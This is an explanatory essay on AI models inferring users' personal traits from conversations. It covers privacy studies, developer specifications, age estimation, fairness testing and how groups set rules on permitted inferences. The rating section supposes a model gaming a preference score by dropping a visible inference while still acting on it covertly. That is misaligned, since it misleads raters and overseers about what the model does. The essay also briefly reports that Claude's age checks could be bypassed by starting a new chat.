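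In 2013, computer scientists were already building programs to predict an author's age and gender, according to the history in *SPARC* (2026). Those programs needed special training for each trait, but Staab and colleagues later showed that general-purpose language models could infer eight traits from 520 real Reddit profiles. The best model's first guess was right about 85 percent of the time.

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) is the most detailed recent test on chatbot conversations. The researchers collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who had also reported their age, gender and country. They removed messages in which people described themselves outright, such as "as a single mother", and asked Llama 3.3, a freely available model, to infer the traits from the rest. They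 scored the model using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a group's members it identifies with the share of its guesses for that group that are correct.

| Trait | Always guessing the largest group | Conventional statistical model | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The model needed only the first 5 percent of a user's messages for at least half of the users whose country or gender it settled on correctly. Country is partly an easy case, because most Brazilians can be identified by their use of Portuguese. The language model was only slightly better than the conventional one at inferring age. Newer models would probably do better than Llama 3.3, which dates from 2024.

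The model made more errors for some groups than for others. It identified 89 percent of the men but only half of the women, and none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. It mistook many Nigerians and Pakistanis for Americans or Britons. Zaman and Garimella read 600 of its explanations and found that it treated technical questions as a sign of a man, and technical skill or fluent English as a sign of a Westerner. A model's stated reasons may not be what caused its answer, but these reasons are consistent with its mistakes. A model that does well across all users may therefore still repeatedly misidentify women who write software as men.

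For 212 of the Indian users, Zaman and Garimella also tested how well a model could infer religion, education, income and voting preference. ChatGPT histories revealed education best, at 0.78, while Google searches revealed more about income. They had also recorded these users' caste but refused to test whether a model could infer it, because success might lend legitimacy to automated caste profiling.

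People reveal more when they discuss their health. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model extracted an average of nine personal traits from each of 240 invented conversations. Its first guess was right for 75 percent of the mental health traits, and one of its first three guesses was right for 95 percent. The model did not have to infer all the traits it extracted, because the imaginary patients often stated facts such as their age.

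### Eighteen people look at their own profiles

None of these tests measured whether users would mind such inferences. Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that reads a person's ChatGPT history and shows what a model could infer from it. They recruited 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States, nine men and nine women aged 18 to 54, of whom 15 used such chatbots daily. The tool read a few messages from each of up to 100 recent conversations per person. It produced 7,395 inferences from 3,746 messages.

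Each participant picked one inference from each of six categories: identity, psychological traits, interests, habits, relationships and goals. From the remaining inferences in each category, the tool then added the one it had scored as most sensitive. One participant had only one inference about relationships, so the study covers 215 inferences instead of 216. Participants rated each inference on separate scales from 1 to 5 for how accurate, useful, intrusive and surprising it was, and how comfortable they were with it.

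The 18 participants were mostly curious. Their average ratings were 4.3 for feeling interested, 1.7 for feeling upset and 4.0 for comfort. One participant compared the display to a journal. Still, 14 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. A participant whom the tool described as possibly isolated reacted with "Oh, my God, it knows." Comfort was lowest, at 1.7, for the 23 inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising.

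Participants rated 166 of the inferences as accurate. Of these, 15 made them uncomfortable, including one about legal records connected with gender identity and others that exposed unpublished research. They also judged 23 accurate inferences not worth the system having, a group that may overlap with the 15. One person who used ChatGPT mainly for work saw no need for it to remember anything about family. Another 22 inferences were both inaccurate and uncomfortable. Correcting every error would not have removed the objections to the accurate inferences.

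Who would use the inference mattered more than anything else the study measured about its use.

| Average comfort, from 1 to 5 | Chatbot provider, to improve conversations | Advertisers, to target ads | Other companies' tools, to act for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inferences | 3.75 | 2.58 | 2.34 |
| About interests | 4.17 | 2.89 | 2.61 |
| About relationships | 3.11 | 2.09 | 2.03 |

When Monteiro and colleagues analysed all the ratings together, they found no clear independent link between accuracy and comfort with any of the three uses. People were more comfortable with the provider using inferences that were useful, but usefulness made no difference to their comfort with advertisers. An advertiser therefore couldn't expect to win these people over by improving its predictions or showing that the inference helped the chatbot.

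The sample was only 18 people. Even if they had been randomly selected from ChatGPT users, the share of users who would object to at least one inference could plausibly be anywhere from 52 to 94 percent. But most participants were keen users, and people horrified by the idea of uploading their history presumably didn't volunteer. The 15 inferences are 7 percent of those rated, but the tool added sensitive ones and participants chose others that stood out, so that percentage is a poor guide to the thousands nobody rated. The tool also shows what a model could infer, which may differ from what ChatGPT does infer. Each question paired one recipient with one purpose, so the results don't show whether people disliked advertisers or advertising. The study is good evidence that an inference can be accurate but unacceptable to people, but weak evidence of how often this happens.

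### Norms that come with a setting

Monteiro and colleagues explain the pattern with contextual integrity, a theory Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. On this view, privacy means that information moves according to the norms of the setting it came from, not that it stays secret. Those norms depend on who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. The woman on dialysis expects her hospital to tell a pharmacist about her treatment. If the hospital gave her landlord the same accurate information, it would break the norms of medicine.

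The theory explains why the same inference could be welcome from a chatbot and unwelcome from an advertiser, much as Kiviat's respondents accepted credit scores more readily in lending than in car insurance. It also covers cases that laws protecting only listed types of data can miss, a weakness Engelmann and Nissenbaum acknowledge. For example, a remark about three mornings a week might not look like health data until someone infers something about the person's health from it.

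Contextual integrity fits inferences less neatly than disclosures, because the woman never disclosed that she is on dialysis. One can still ask whether she would expect a model to infer it from a letter about rent, and what she would want done with that inference. The harder problem is that chatbots have few settled norms. People use the same chatbot for medical questions, work and private reflection, often within an hour. In Monteiro and colleagues' study, 12 of the 18 participants complained of inferences that fell outside their main purpose for using ChatGPT. A rule-maker can use contextual integrity to work out which questions to ask about a new use, but can't answer them with the theory alone when people's expectations conflict.

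### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Developers have begun to answer some of these questions in specifications, which are written statements of how a model should behave and which considerations it should weigh. OpenAI's specification is called the Model Spec, and the company describes it as its formal framework for model behaviour (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026).

Two passages in the edition that OpenAI (2025) published on 27 October directly concern personal traits. One discourages unprompted comments about traits such as race or accent. In its example, a user wants help with an interview question about what makes them unique, and the model should not suggest mentioning a South African background that it inferred from their accent. The other says that the model's approach should stay the same if only the demographic details of a request change, unless those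 details are relevant. The summaries of the 18 December 2025 and 18 August 2026 updates in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention no change to either passage.

The passage on comments covers what a model says and the passage on consistency covers how it treats people, but neither stops it from drawing the inference. Preventing that would be difficult anyway, because the same connections help the model understand what the user means. The exception for relevant details also leaves open which details count as relevant, much as the EU's ban on social scoring leaves open what counts as "unrelated".

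Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), published on 21 January, relies less on rules. Most of it sets out factors, including privacy and equality, for the company's model, Claude, to weigh. But it firmly bars businesses that build products on Claude from having it help them discriminate illegally against the products' users or collect those users' data unlawfully. What this limit forbids therefore depends on legislatures, whose laws differ from place to place. A business that uses marital status to price car insurance could comply in one state and break the rule in another.

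### Guessing a user's age

Age is the trait both companies openly want to infer. OpenAI's December 2025 update added principles for users aged 13 to 17. For example, a model should refuse romantic or violent role-play with them and encourage a teenager in danger to turn to trusted adults. OpenAI has to know which users are teenagers to apply these principles, and The Verge Today reported that it was in the early stages of launching a model to estimate users' ages. The company began rolling out the model in January 2026. Anyone the model classifies as under 18 gets the teenage safeguards, and a misclassified adult can prove their age.

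Such mistakes could be common even if the model is good. Suppose 500 of 10,000 users are under 18, and the model flags 90 percent of them and 5 percent of the adults. It then restricts 450 minors and 475 adults, so more than half of the people it restricts are adults. OpenAI can defend this because the restriction is mild and reversible, and because missing a child may do more harm than annoying an adult. That defense depends on the purpose, and few people would accept the same error rate if the company used the guess to set prices.

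Anthropic's consumer chatbot, Claude, is for adults only, so an adult mistaken for a minor could lose their account. According to The Verge Today, the company flags users who say they are minors and has been developing a system to detect "subtle conversational signs" of youth and disable those users' accounts. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should adjust its behaviour when there are signs that it is talking to a minor, but should not assume someone's age from indirect or inconclusive information. Too much caution about inferring age can leave minors undetected. Common Sense Media (2026), which reviews technology for families, found in March that Claude's age checks did not trigger consistently and that a user could get around them by starting a new chat.

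### What a low rating can mean

Specifications affect a model only through training, and much of that training relies on people's judgments of its answers. Typically a rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The developer then fits a score, r, to each answer so that the scores reproduce the raters' choices:

chance that a rater prefers B to A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_B − r_A))

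The developer trains the model to write answers with high scores. Suppose answer A to the woman's request contains the letter and adds that a kidney charity might help with her rent, since she is on dialysis. Answer B contains only the letter. If 70 out of 100 raters prefer B, its score is higher by ln(70 ÷ 30), or 0.85. This difference would be the same whatever reasons the 70 had, though different reasons call for different changes.

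| Why a rater rejected answer A | What the rater would want changed |
|---|---|
| She may be having physiotherapy | Make the inference more accurate, or have the model ask |
| A letter about rent is no occasion for working out a diagnosis | Stop the model from acting on the inference |
| Using the inference is fine, but announcing it is tactless | Change the wording, perhaps by listing several sources of help |

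A model can get the higher score just by leaving out the sentence about dialysis. It may still use the inference to choose its tone or advice, which would suit the third rater but defeat the second rater's purpose. One participant in Monteiro and colleagues' study found visible recommendations less intrusive than a chatbot that quietly changed how it talked to them.

People objected to automated decisions for several different reasons long before chatbots became common. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) showed people fictional cases, such as a refused loan or a car insurance premium set by a tracking device. Participants objected to arbitrariness, to being judged by generalisations from other people, and to indignity. Better data might make decisions less arbitrary but would not address the indignity. A single fairness rating would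 not distinguish between these complaints.

A developer can reduce the ambiguity by giving raters detailed instructions, but the raters are then just applying the developer's decision about which inferences are proper. Raters also usually judge strangers' conversations. The woman knows whether she is on dialysis, but a rater has to guess, so even a rater asked only about accuracy may be judging how plausible the inference sounds.

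### Swapping the names

Developers and researchers also test models directly by sending the same request under different names and comparing the answers. The method resembles Agan and Starr's fictitious job applications and has the same strength. If only the name changes, any consistent difference in the answers is caused by the name and whatever the model associates with it.

In 2024 OpenAI published such a test of ChatGPT, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*. In one example, a user asked for five simple projects for "ECE". The model suggested projects for early childhood education when the user had a woman's name, and for electrical and computer engineering when the user had a man's name. Suppose the two subjects have equally many students, and women make up 95 percent of the first and 20 percent of the second. A woman who asks about ECE then has an 83 percent chance of meaning early childhood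 education, and a man has a 94 percent chance of meaning engineering. Both guesses are usually right, but a woman studying engineering can make the familiar complaint that she was judged by her group.

The test detects the difference but doesn't show whether the model should be allowed to guess this way. OpenAI had to add a second step, in which another model judged whether each difference reflected a harmful stereotype. Fewer than 1 percent did, by a standard that someone had to choose. In this case, the model could avoid the dispute by briefly asking the user which ECE they meant.

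A model that gives the same answer under every name also offers only limited reassurance. Zaman and Garimella's model inferred gender from the topics people wrote about, without access to their names. Changing the name at the top of a long conversation about Linux leaves those clues in place.

Wang, Phan and colleagues argued in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) that a model should sometimes give different answers for different groups. For example, American law makes men but not women liable for the military draft, so a model that gave the same answer for both would pass a swap test and be wrong. They tested ten models on 16,000 questions they had written about eight situations, some of which call for treating groups differently and some of which don't. They found that ordinary bias tests don't measure how well a model tells these situations apart, and that existing methods of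 reducing bias can weaken this ability.

Their paper separates questions with a factual answer, such as who is liable for the draft, from questions whose answer depends on values, such as whether an insult does more harm to one group than to another. A developer can check a model's answer to the draft question against the law. For questions that depend on values, somebody has to decide which answers count as correct, and people who disagree about the value will mark the same answer differently.

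## Writing rules for AI systems when people disagree about permitted inferences

Anyone deciding which inferences an AI model may draw can start with the structure of earlier rules on contested predictors. Legislators, judges and regulators usually specified who could not use a predictor, for what purpose and with which exceptions, and sometimes who could change the rule later. The table divides these choices into ten parts and fills in each one for an invented case, a model that helps a landlord choose among applicants for a flat. These draft rules would add to whatever housing law already requires.

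| Part of the rule | Draft for tenant screening | Earlier rule with a similar part |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Rent paid over 30 days late in the past three years; no other signal until the panel approves it | California's list of factors for car insurance |
| Conclusion | The chance of unpaid rent, and nothing about health, family or character | The EU's ban on predicting crime from a profile |
| Purpose | Choosing a tenant, not setting the rent | Texas's ban on pricing by willingness to pay |
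| People affected | All applicants and anyone who would live with them | Australia's genetic testing Act, which also covers relatives' tests |
| Recipient | This landlord only | Canada's exemption for health professionals |
| Weight | Can lower an applicant by one grade out of five at most | California's limit on the weight of optional factors |
| Exceptions | Late rent caused by illness, bereavement, divorce or redundancy; the model must ask | The model law on credit scores |
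| Proxy test | The signal must predict unpaid rent among people of the same sex and ethnic group | Colorado's testing duty for insurers |
| Who may change it | A named panel that publishes its reasons | California's elected insurance commissioner |
| Review date | Two years, checking unpaid rent and who found a home | Australia's five-year review |

A shorter rule, such as "treat applicants fairly", would leave the model to fill in all ten parts. Some entries try to correct weaknesses in the earlier rules. The limit on weight replaces a sole-factor rule, which a landlord could satisfy by mentioning almost anything else about the applicant. The model has to ask about misfortunes because someone going through a divorce may never send a written request.

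### Three requests from a landlord

Suppose the woman whose letter pointed to dialysis now applies for a cheaper flat and encloses the letter to explain why she once paid her rent late. The landlord asks the model whether she is seriously ill. The draft allows only conclusions about unpaid rent, so the model should decline, even though its guess would have an 80 percent chance of being right. It should also disregard the late payment, because she had missed work for hospital visits. She said so herself, so the model can apply the exception without working out what the visits were for.

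The landlord then asks the model to mark down applicants who have moved often, because in his experience they stop paying. Past addresses are not on the list, so the model leaves them out and the question goes to the panel. Suppose the panel obtains records of past tenancies and finds that 12 percent of frequent movers fell behind on rent, compared with 8 percent of other tenants. But three-quarters of the frequent movers belong to one ethnic group, compared with a quarter of the other tenants. Regardless of how often they had moved, 14 percent of tenants in that group fell behind, compared with 6 percent of tenants outside it. Frequent moving therefore fails the proxy test, because it predicts unpaid rent only through its correlation with ethnicity.

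The model could not have detected this during the conversation, which includes only a handful of applications and no record of who paid. Even if the model is instructed to "avoid proxies", somebody has to run the test in advance, on thousands of tenancies and with data on ethnicity that landlords may not hold.

Nobody foresaw the landlord's last request. An applicant's AI assistant sent out her application with a list of the 200 other landlords it wrote to still in the file. The landlord asks whether the list means that everyone else is turning her down. Under the draft, the model must again ignore this signal. That protects the applicant, but the panel now has to decide about a practice too new for anyone to have data on.

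The panel's members may all have supported the ban on guessing about health, but if they had different reasons, they will extend it to new cases differently.

| Reason for banning guesses about health | Does it also rule out counting the 200 applications? |
|---|---|
| People do not choose to be ill | No, because she chose to apply widely |
| She mentioned the hospital only to explain the late rent | Yes, because she never meant him to see the list |
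| A letter is weak evidence of illness | Only if the number of applications is weak evidence too |

The panel's members did not need to notice this disagreement while health was the only question. They might still agree on an answer by copying the model law on credit scores, which counts mortgage inquiries made close together as one. The panel could likewise count a month's applications as one. Each member could accept that for their own reasons, as Sunstein would recommend, but they would disagree again over the next new signal.

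### Majorities that contradict each other

Voting does not reliably settle such disagreements, even when everyone accepts the same test. Suppose a panel of a landlord, a statistician and a tenant adviser is considering whether to add missed credit card payments to the list. They have agreed to allow a signal only if it improves predictions of unpaid rent and applicants can fairly be held responsible for it. The statistician thinks missed card payments do not improve the predictions of a model that already uses the rent record. The tenant adviser thinks they do, but that people often miss payments through bad luck.

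| | Does it improve predictions? | Is it fair to hold applicants responsible? | Allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Statistician | No | Yes | No |
| Tenant adviser | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member has reasoned correctly from the agreed test, but the panel as a whole has not. It has found by two votes to one that the signal meets each condition, but also by two votes to one that the model may not use it. This happens because a different pair of members forms the majority on each condition, and only the landlord belongs to both pairs.

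Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts with several judges. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) showed that it can affect any group that votes on connected questions, and called it the discursive dilemma. In one of their examples, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. A different majority accepts each of the three reasons for buying it: the danger is serious, the device would work, and the workers could bear the loss of pay. Yet all three vote against buying it, because each rejects one of the reasons.

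The panel could vote only on the reasons and accept the verdict they imply, which would let the model count card payments. It could vote only on the verdict, which would bar the model from counting them, but the panel could not defend that result from its own findings. It could also overturn one of those findings to fit the verdict. Voting on reasons suits a body that has to publish them, because an applicant can then challenge each one, but here it would allow a signal that most of the panel wants to exclude. If the panel thinks wrongly allowing a signal does more harm than wrongly excluding one, it could require a signal to pass both votes.

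No voting system removes the problem altogether. List and Pettit proved that if members may hold any consistent set of views, no procedure that meets a few modest conditions, similar to those in Kenneth Arrow's theorem about elections, will always produce a consistent result. List (2002) showed in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* that majority voting can still produce consistent results if the members can stand in a line so that, on every question, all those who say yes are on one side of all those who say no. With an odd number of members, the person in the middle is then in every majority, so the group's views match that person's and are consistent if that person's are.

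The panel can't form such a line. The landlord has to stand in the middle to keep the two yes votes on each reason together, but the landlord is also the only member who votes yes on the verdict, with a no vote on either side. A line would be possible if members differed only in how strict they were. Disputes about permitted inferences often involve at least two separate disagreements, one about what predicts and one about what is fair.

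Developers who consult the public likewise choose whether to have people vote on verdicts, by ranking a model's finished answers, or on reasons, by voting on general principles. If the developer trains the model on the winning principles, the model may learn to do things that most of those voters would have rejected.

### What the public was asked

*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes an early large attempt to let the public write principles for a model. About 1,000 American adults submitted over 1,100 statements on an online platform and cast more than 38,000 votes. The developers turned the statements into a constitution (a list of principles for the model) and trained a model on it. According to the review *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), the resulting model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did as well on standard tests.

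The participants voted on statements one at a time, so the method is vulnerable to the discursive dilemma. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes that the process offers no formal guarantees and suggests treating the choice of a constitution as an election with several winners. Such elections can be designed to give minorities a share of the seats. But elected politicians can negotiate with each other and principles can't, so the developer would still have to specify what the model should do when a principle backed by landlords conflicts with one backed by tenants.

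For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of a series of contentious requests. A model then ranked the same answers by OpenAI's specification. Participants agreed with the model about 80 percent of the time and disagreed most about political, sexual and graphic content, and about criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the changes that the rankings suggested and rejected or postponed others. It did not ask participants whether the new wording matched what they had meant.

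The same project also collected reasons. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) includes about 15,000 criteria for answers to 986 requests, each with ratings from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this). In a follow-up study, scores built from these criteria picked the answer a person preferred a little over 60 percent of the time, a modest success compared with 50 percent for guessing. Developers can also read the criteria to see what people wanted, which they can't learn from a ranking alone.

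Averaging ratings can hide disagreement about a criterion. In the fuller version of the scores, a criterion counts in proportion to its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Suppose 16 people rate "use the applicant's credit record", and eight give it +9 while eight give it −9. The average is zero, so the criterion drops out of the score, just as it would if all 16 had rated it zero. A criterion that all 16 rate +1 counts for 2. A shorter version of the data keeps up to four highly rated criteria per request that don't conflict, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views among participants.

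Such divisions are common. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than language models' answers did. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) argues that developers who train one model for everyone rely on an "illusion of consensus", and suggests adapting answers to each user.

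That suggestion works well for tone but badly for tenant screening, where the user is the landlord. The model would apply the landlord's values to an applicant who never took part in the conversation. Researchers have also proposed models that reproduce the spread of opinion in a population. If 60 percent of the public would count missed card payments against applicants, such a model might count them against 60 percent of applicants and ignore them for the rest, although nobody in the survey had asked for applicants to be treated inconsistently.

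Another approach adapts models to whole countries. To test one such model, *PLURAL* (2026) asked people in India, Brazil and Japan which of two answers was more typical of values commonly held there. Their choices can show whether a model reflects local opinion, but rules against discrimination often exist because local opinion was hostile to the people they protect.

### Permission as a separate question

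Most of this research did not ask whether an accurate inference was permissible. The bilingual study *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) had people rate answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and stereotyping. A rater who disliked an answer about a tenant's health could mark it down for insensitivity, but could not record that the guess was right and the model should not have made it. In *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) asked 197 people whether ten uses of AI, such as an AI lawyer, were acceptable, but did not ask about the inferences a system would draw.

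Two projects came closer to this question by asking about rules for everyone. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the developers of the Swiss language model Apertus wrote a charter of 11 principles for controversial topics and asked Swiss residents how far chatbots should follow each one. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) asked 51 people which of two constitutions they preferred for themselves and which they preferred for governing AI across the United States. Another 50 people judged individual principles in the same two ways. It makes sense to ask both questions because a landlord might want a model that tells him everything but vote for a general rule that models withhold some information. Neither project separated whether an inference is accurate from whether it should be permitted.

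The clearest exceptions come from privacy research. Monteiro and colleagues distinguished wrong inferences from correct ones that people still wanted hidden. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) measured comfort separately from accuracy. Its participants mentioned accuracy more often as a reason for comfort (33.6 percent) than for discomfort (15.5 percent). When an accurate inference made people less comfortable, 65.3 percent said the information was sensitive or private. One person was happy with a correct guess about their line of work because most people already knew it.

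Feeling comfortable with an inference is different from thinking it should be allowed. An applicant may feel uneasy when a model infers her income but still accept that a landlord may consider it. She may also feel comfortable with an inference about herself that she would forbid for others. Kiviat's insurance survey, which took accuracy as given, is a better example to follow. A survey about tenant screening could state that a guess is right four times in five, then ask separately whether the model may make it, whether the landlord may see it and whether it may affect who gets the flat.

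### Learning from decided cases

A developer could also collect decisions about particular requests and have the model reason from them, as judges reason from precedent. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) compares this approach with Sunstein's account of how judges can agree on cases without agreeing on principles. Caputo compares training on a constitution with the theory of Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher who thought judges should look for the principles that best justify past decisions.

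Precedents would help the landlord's model with ordinary requests. Once the panel has ruled on the letter about hospital visits, a letter about visits to a psychiatrist is easy to handle. Precedents help less with the 200 applications, which resemble credit inquiries in one respect and past addresses in another. The model needs the panel's reasons for its earlier decisions to choose the right comparison, so the panel should record them, including those on which its members disagreed.

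General principles give models even less guidance. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which five language models judged whether answers in real conversations complied with 56 rules from Anthropic's published constitutions. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The five most disputed rules included one that is about as close as a constitution comes to a rule on permitted inferences. It told models to "minimize assumptions about the user not explicitly supported by the dialogue".

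The figure may overstate the disagreement. If each of the five models independently departed from the usual answer in 13 percent of conversations, at least one would do so in about half of them. All five are also well behind today's best models, though even a better model can't settle a question that the rule leaves open. Telling the models how to interpret a rule, for example narrowly or by its purpose, generally reduced disagreement, but models can agree on a reading that the rule's supporters would reject.

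### What a statute has and a model lacks

When Lara proposed to end pricing by marital status in California, insurers knew who would decide and where to object. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a process for changing individual elements of its specification as the company learns from use and feedback. Users can comment, but an applicant whom the model has rated lower has no right to a hearing. As He and colleagues point out, courts can correct one another on appeal and consult the record of how legislators drafted a law, but model training has no equivalent.

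Companies had to notify American drivers about credit records, but a person judged by an AI system may not know that there is anything to challenge. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) lists the usual obstacles to challenging an algorithm's decision, even where governments owe people due process: no notice, a poor explanation and no instructions for appealing. Private companies often do no better. In a survey of 519 social media users that the paper cites, 230 had appealed against a platform's decision, and many of them had received no instructions or no reply.

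European law gives people who face a solely automated decision the right to have a person intervene, to state their case and to contest the result. An applicant might be able to use this right if landlords draw strongly on a model's ranking, as the German bank did with SCHUFA's scores. But contesting a decision usually means showing that it was wrong by the decision-maker's own standards, which is how Freiesleben and colleagues define it. An applicant who accepts the facts but objects to the rule needs to appeal to the people who wrote it. The tenant rule would therefore need two kinds of appeal, one to the landlord about mistakes in the file and one to the panel about the use of the signal.

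A general-purpose model also has to work out which rule applies, whereas insurers know that an insurance statute covers them. A landlord could paste in ten applicants' letters and ask for a summary of everyone's health problems without mentioning the flat. The same request would be proper from a doctor, and the model can't check who is asking. Even if it refuses, the landlord can read the letters himself. A developer's rule binds the model and perhaps, through its terms of service, the customer, but it can't replace a law that binds the landlord.

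### Local law, accuracy or stricter limits

Some people conclude that models should simply follow local law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for giving law a larger role. In democracies, legislators make laws in public and have to face voters, and courts test the wording in real disputes and explain their decisions, whereas companies write specifications largely in private. A model that followed local law would also adapt when a legislature changed the law, and a Californian company would not impose its views about tenants on Brazil.

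The model would have to identify which law is local. Kolt and colleagues list as candidates the places where the system operates and where its servers, the developer, the user and the people affected are. For a decision about a flat, the flat's location is the natural choice, but no choice is as obvious for an employer who screens remote workers in six countries. The law may also not address a practice at all. Many American states had no law on pricing car insurance by race, so customers there depended partly on insurers' own caution. A model that did only what the law required would not provide that protection. Kolt and colleagues accept this and call legal compliance a "lower bound".

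A model that follows only the letter of a law may also find a way around it, for example by replacing a forbidden signal with a proxy. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) objects to telling the model to follow the law's spirit instead, because it would then have to work out the law's purpose, which brings back the disagreement about values that the law was supposed to settle. Participants in OpenAI's project considered a related problem, a request from a manager who thought women too emotional to lead and asked how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. On average, they rated giving the manager guidance that stayed within the law as something the model should avoid.

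Others would let a model use whatever predicts best unless the law forbids it. They can argue that nobody elected the developer to set further limits, and that a landlord who owns one flat may be unable to pay the mortgage if the tenant stops paying. They can also cite what happened when employers lost access to criminal records. If the model withholds a useful signal, the landlord may fall back on an applicant's name or accent, and applicants with good records lose their best way to stand out. This is a good reason to test the effects of any restriction and to exclude any signal that doesn't predict.

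An inference's accuracy is a weak reason to treat the law's silence as permission, because legislators could hardly have approved inferences that no landlord could draw when they wrote the law. Accuracy also doesn't determine who should bear the harm from mistakes. A landlord who wrongly rejects a reliable applicant will probably find another, while the applicant may go without a home.

Developers can set stricter limits than the law does without waiting for a legislature. They also have more reason to do so than an individual landlord, because thousands of landlords may use the same system. Suppose an applicant has an even chance with each of five landlords. If the landlords have their own prejudices and decide independently, the chance that all five reject her is about 3 percent. If all five follow the same model, it could be 50 percent.

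The same reach makes a developer's mistakes more harmful, including mistakes of excessive caution. A company that bans a useful signal bans it for every customer at once, and the people harmed by the ban can't vote the company out. Stricter limits are therefore easiest to defend when the inference is about someone outside the conversation, who has not agreed to it and may never learn of it, and hard to defend when people ask about themselves. If the woman who spends three mornings a week at the hospital asks which benefits she could claim, a model that refused to consider her illness in order to protect her would be withholding help she asked for.
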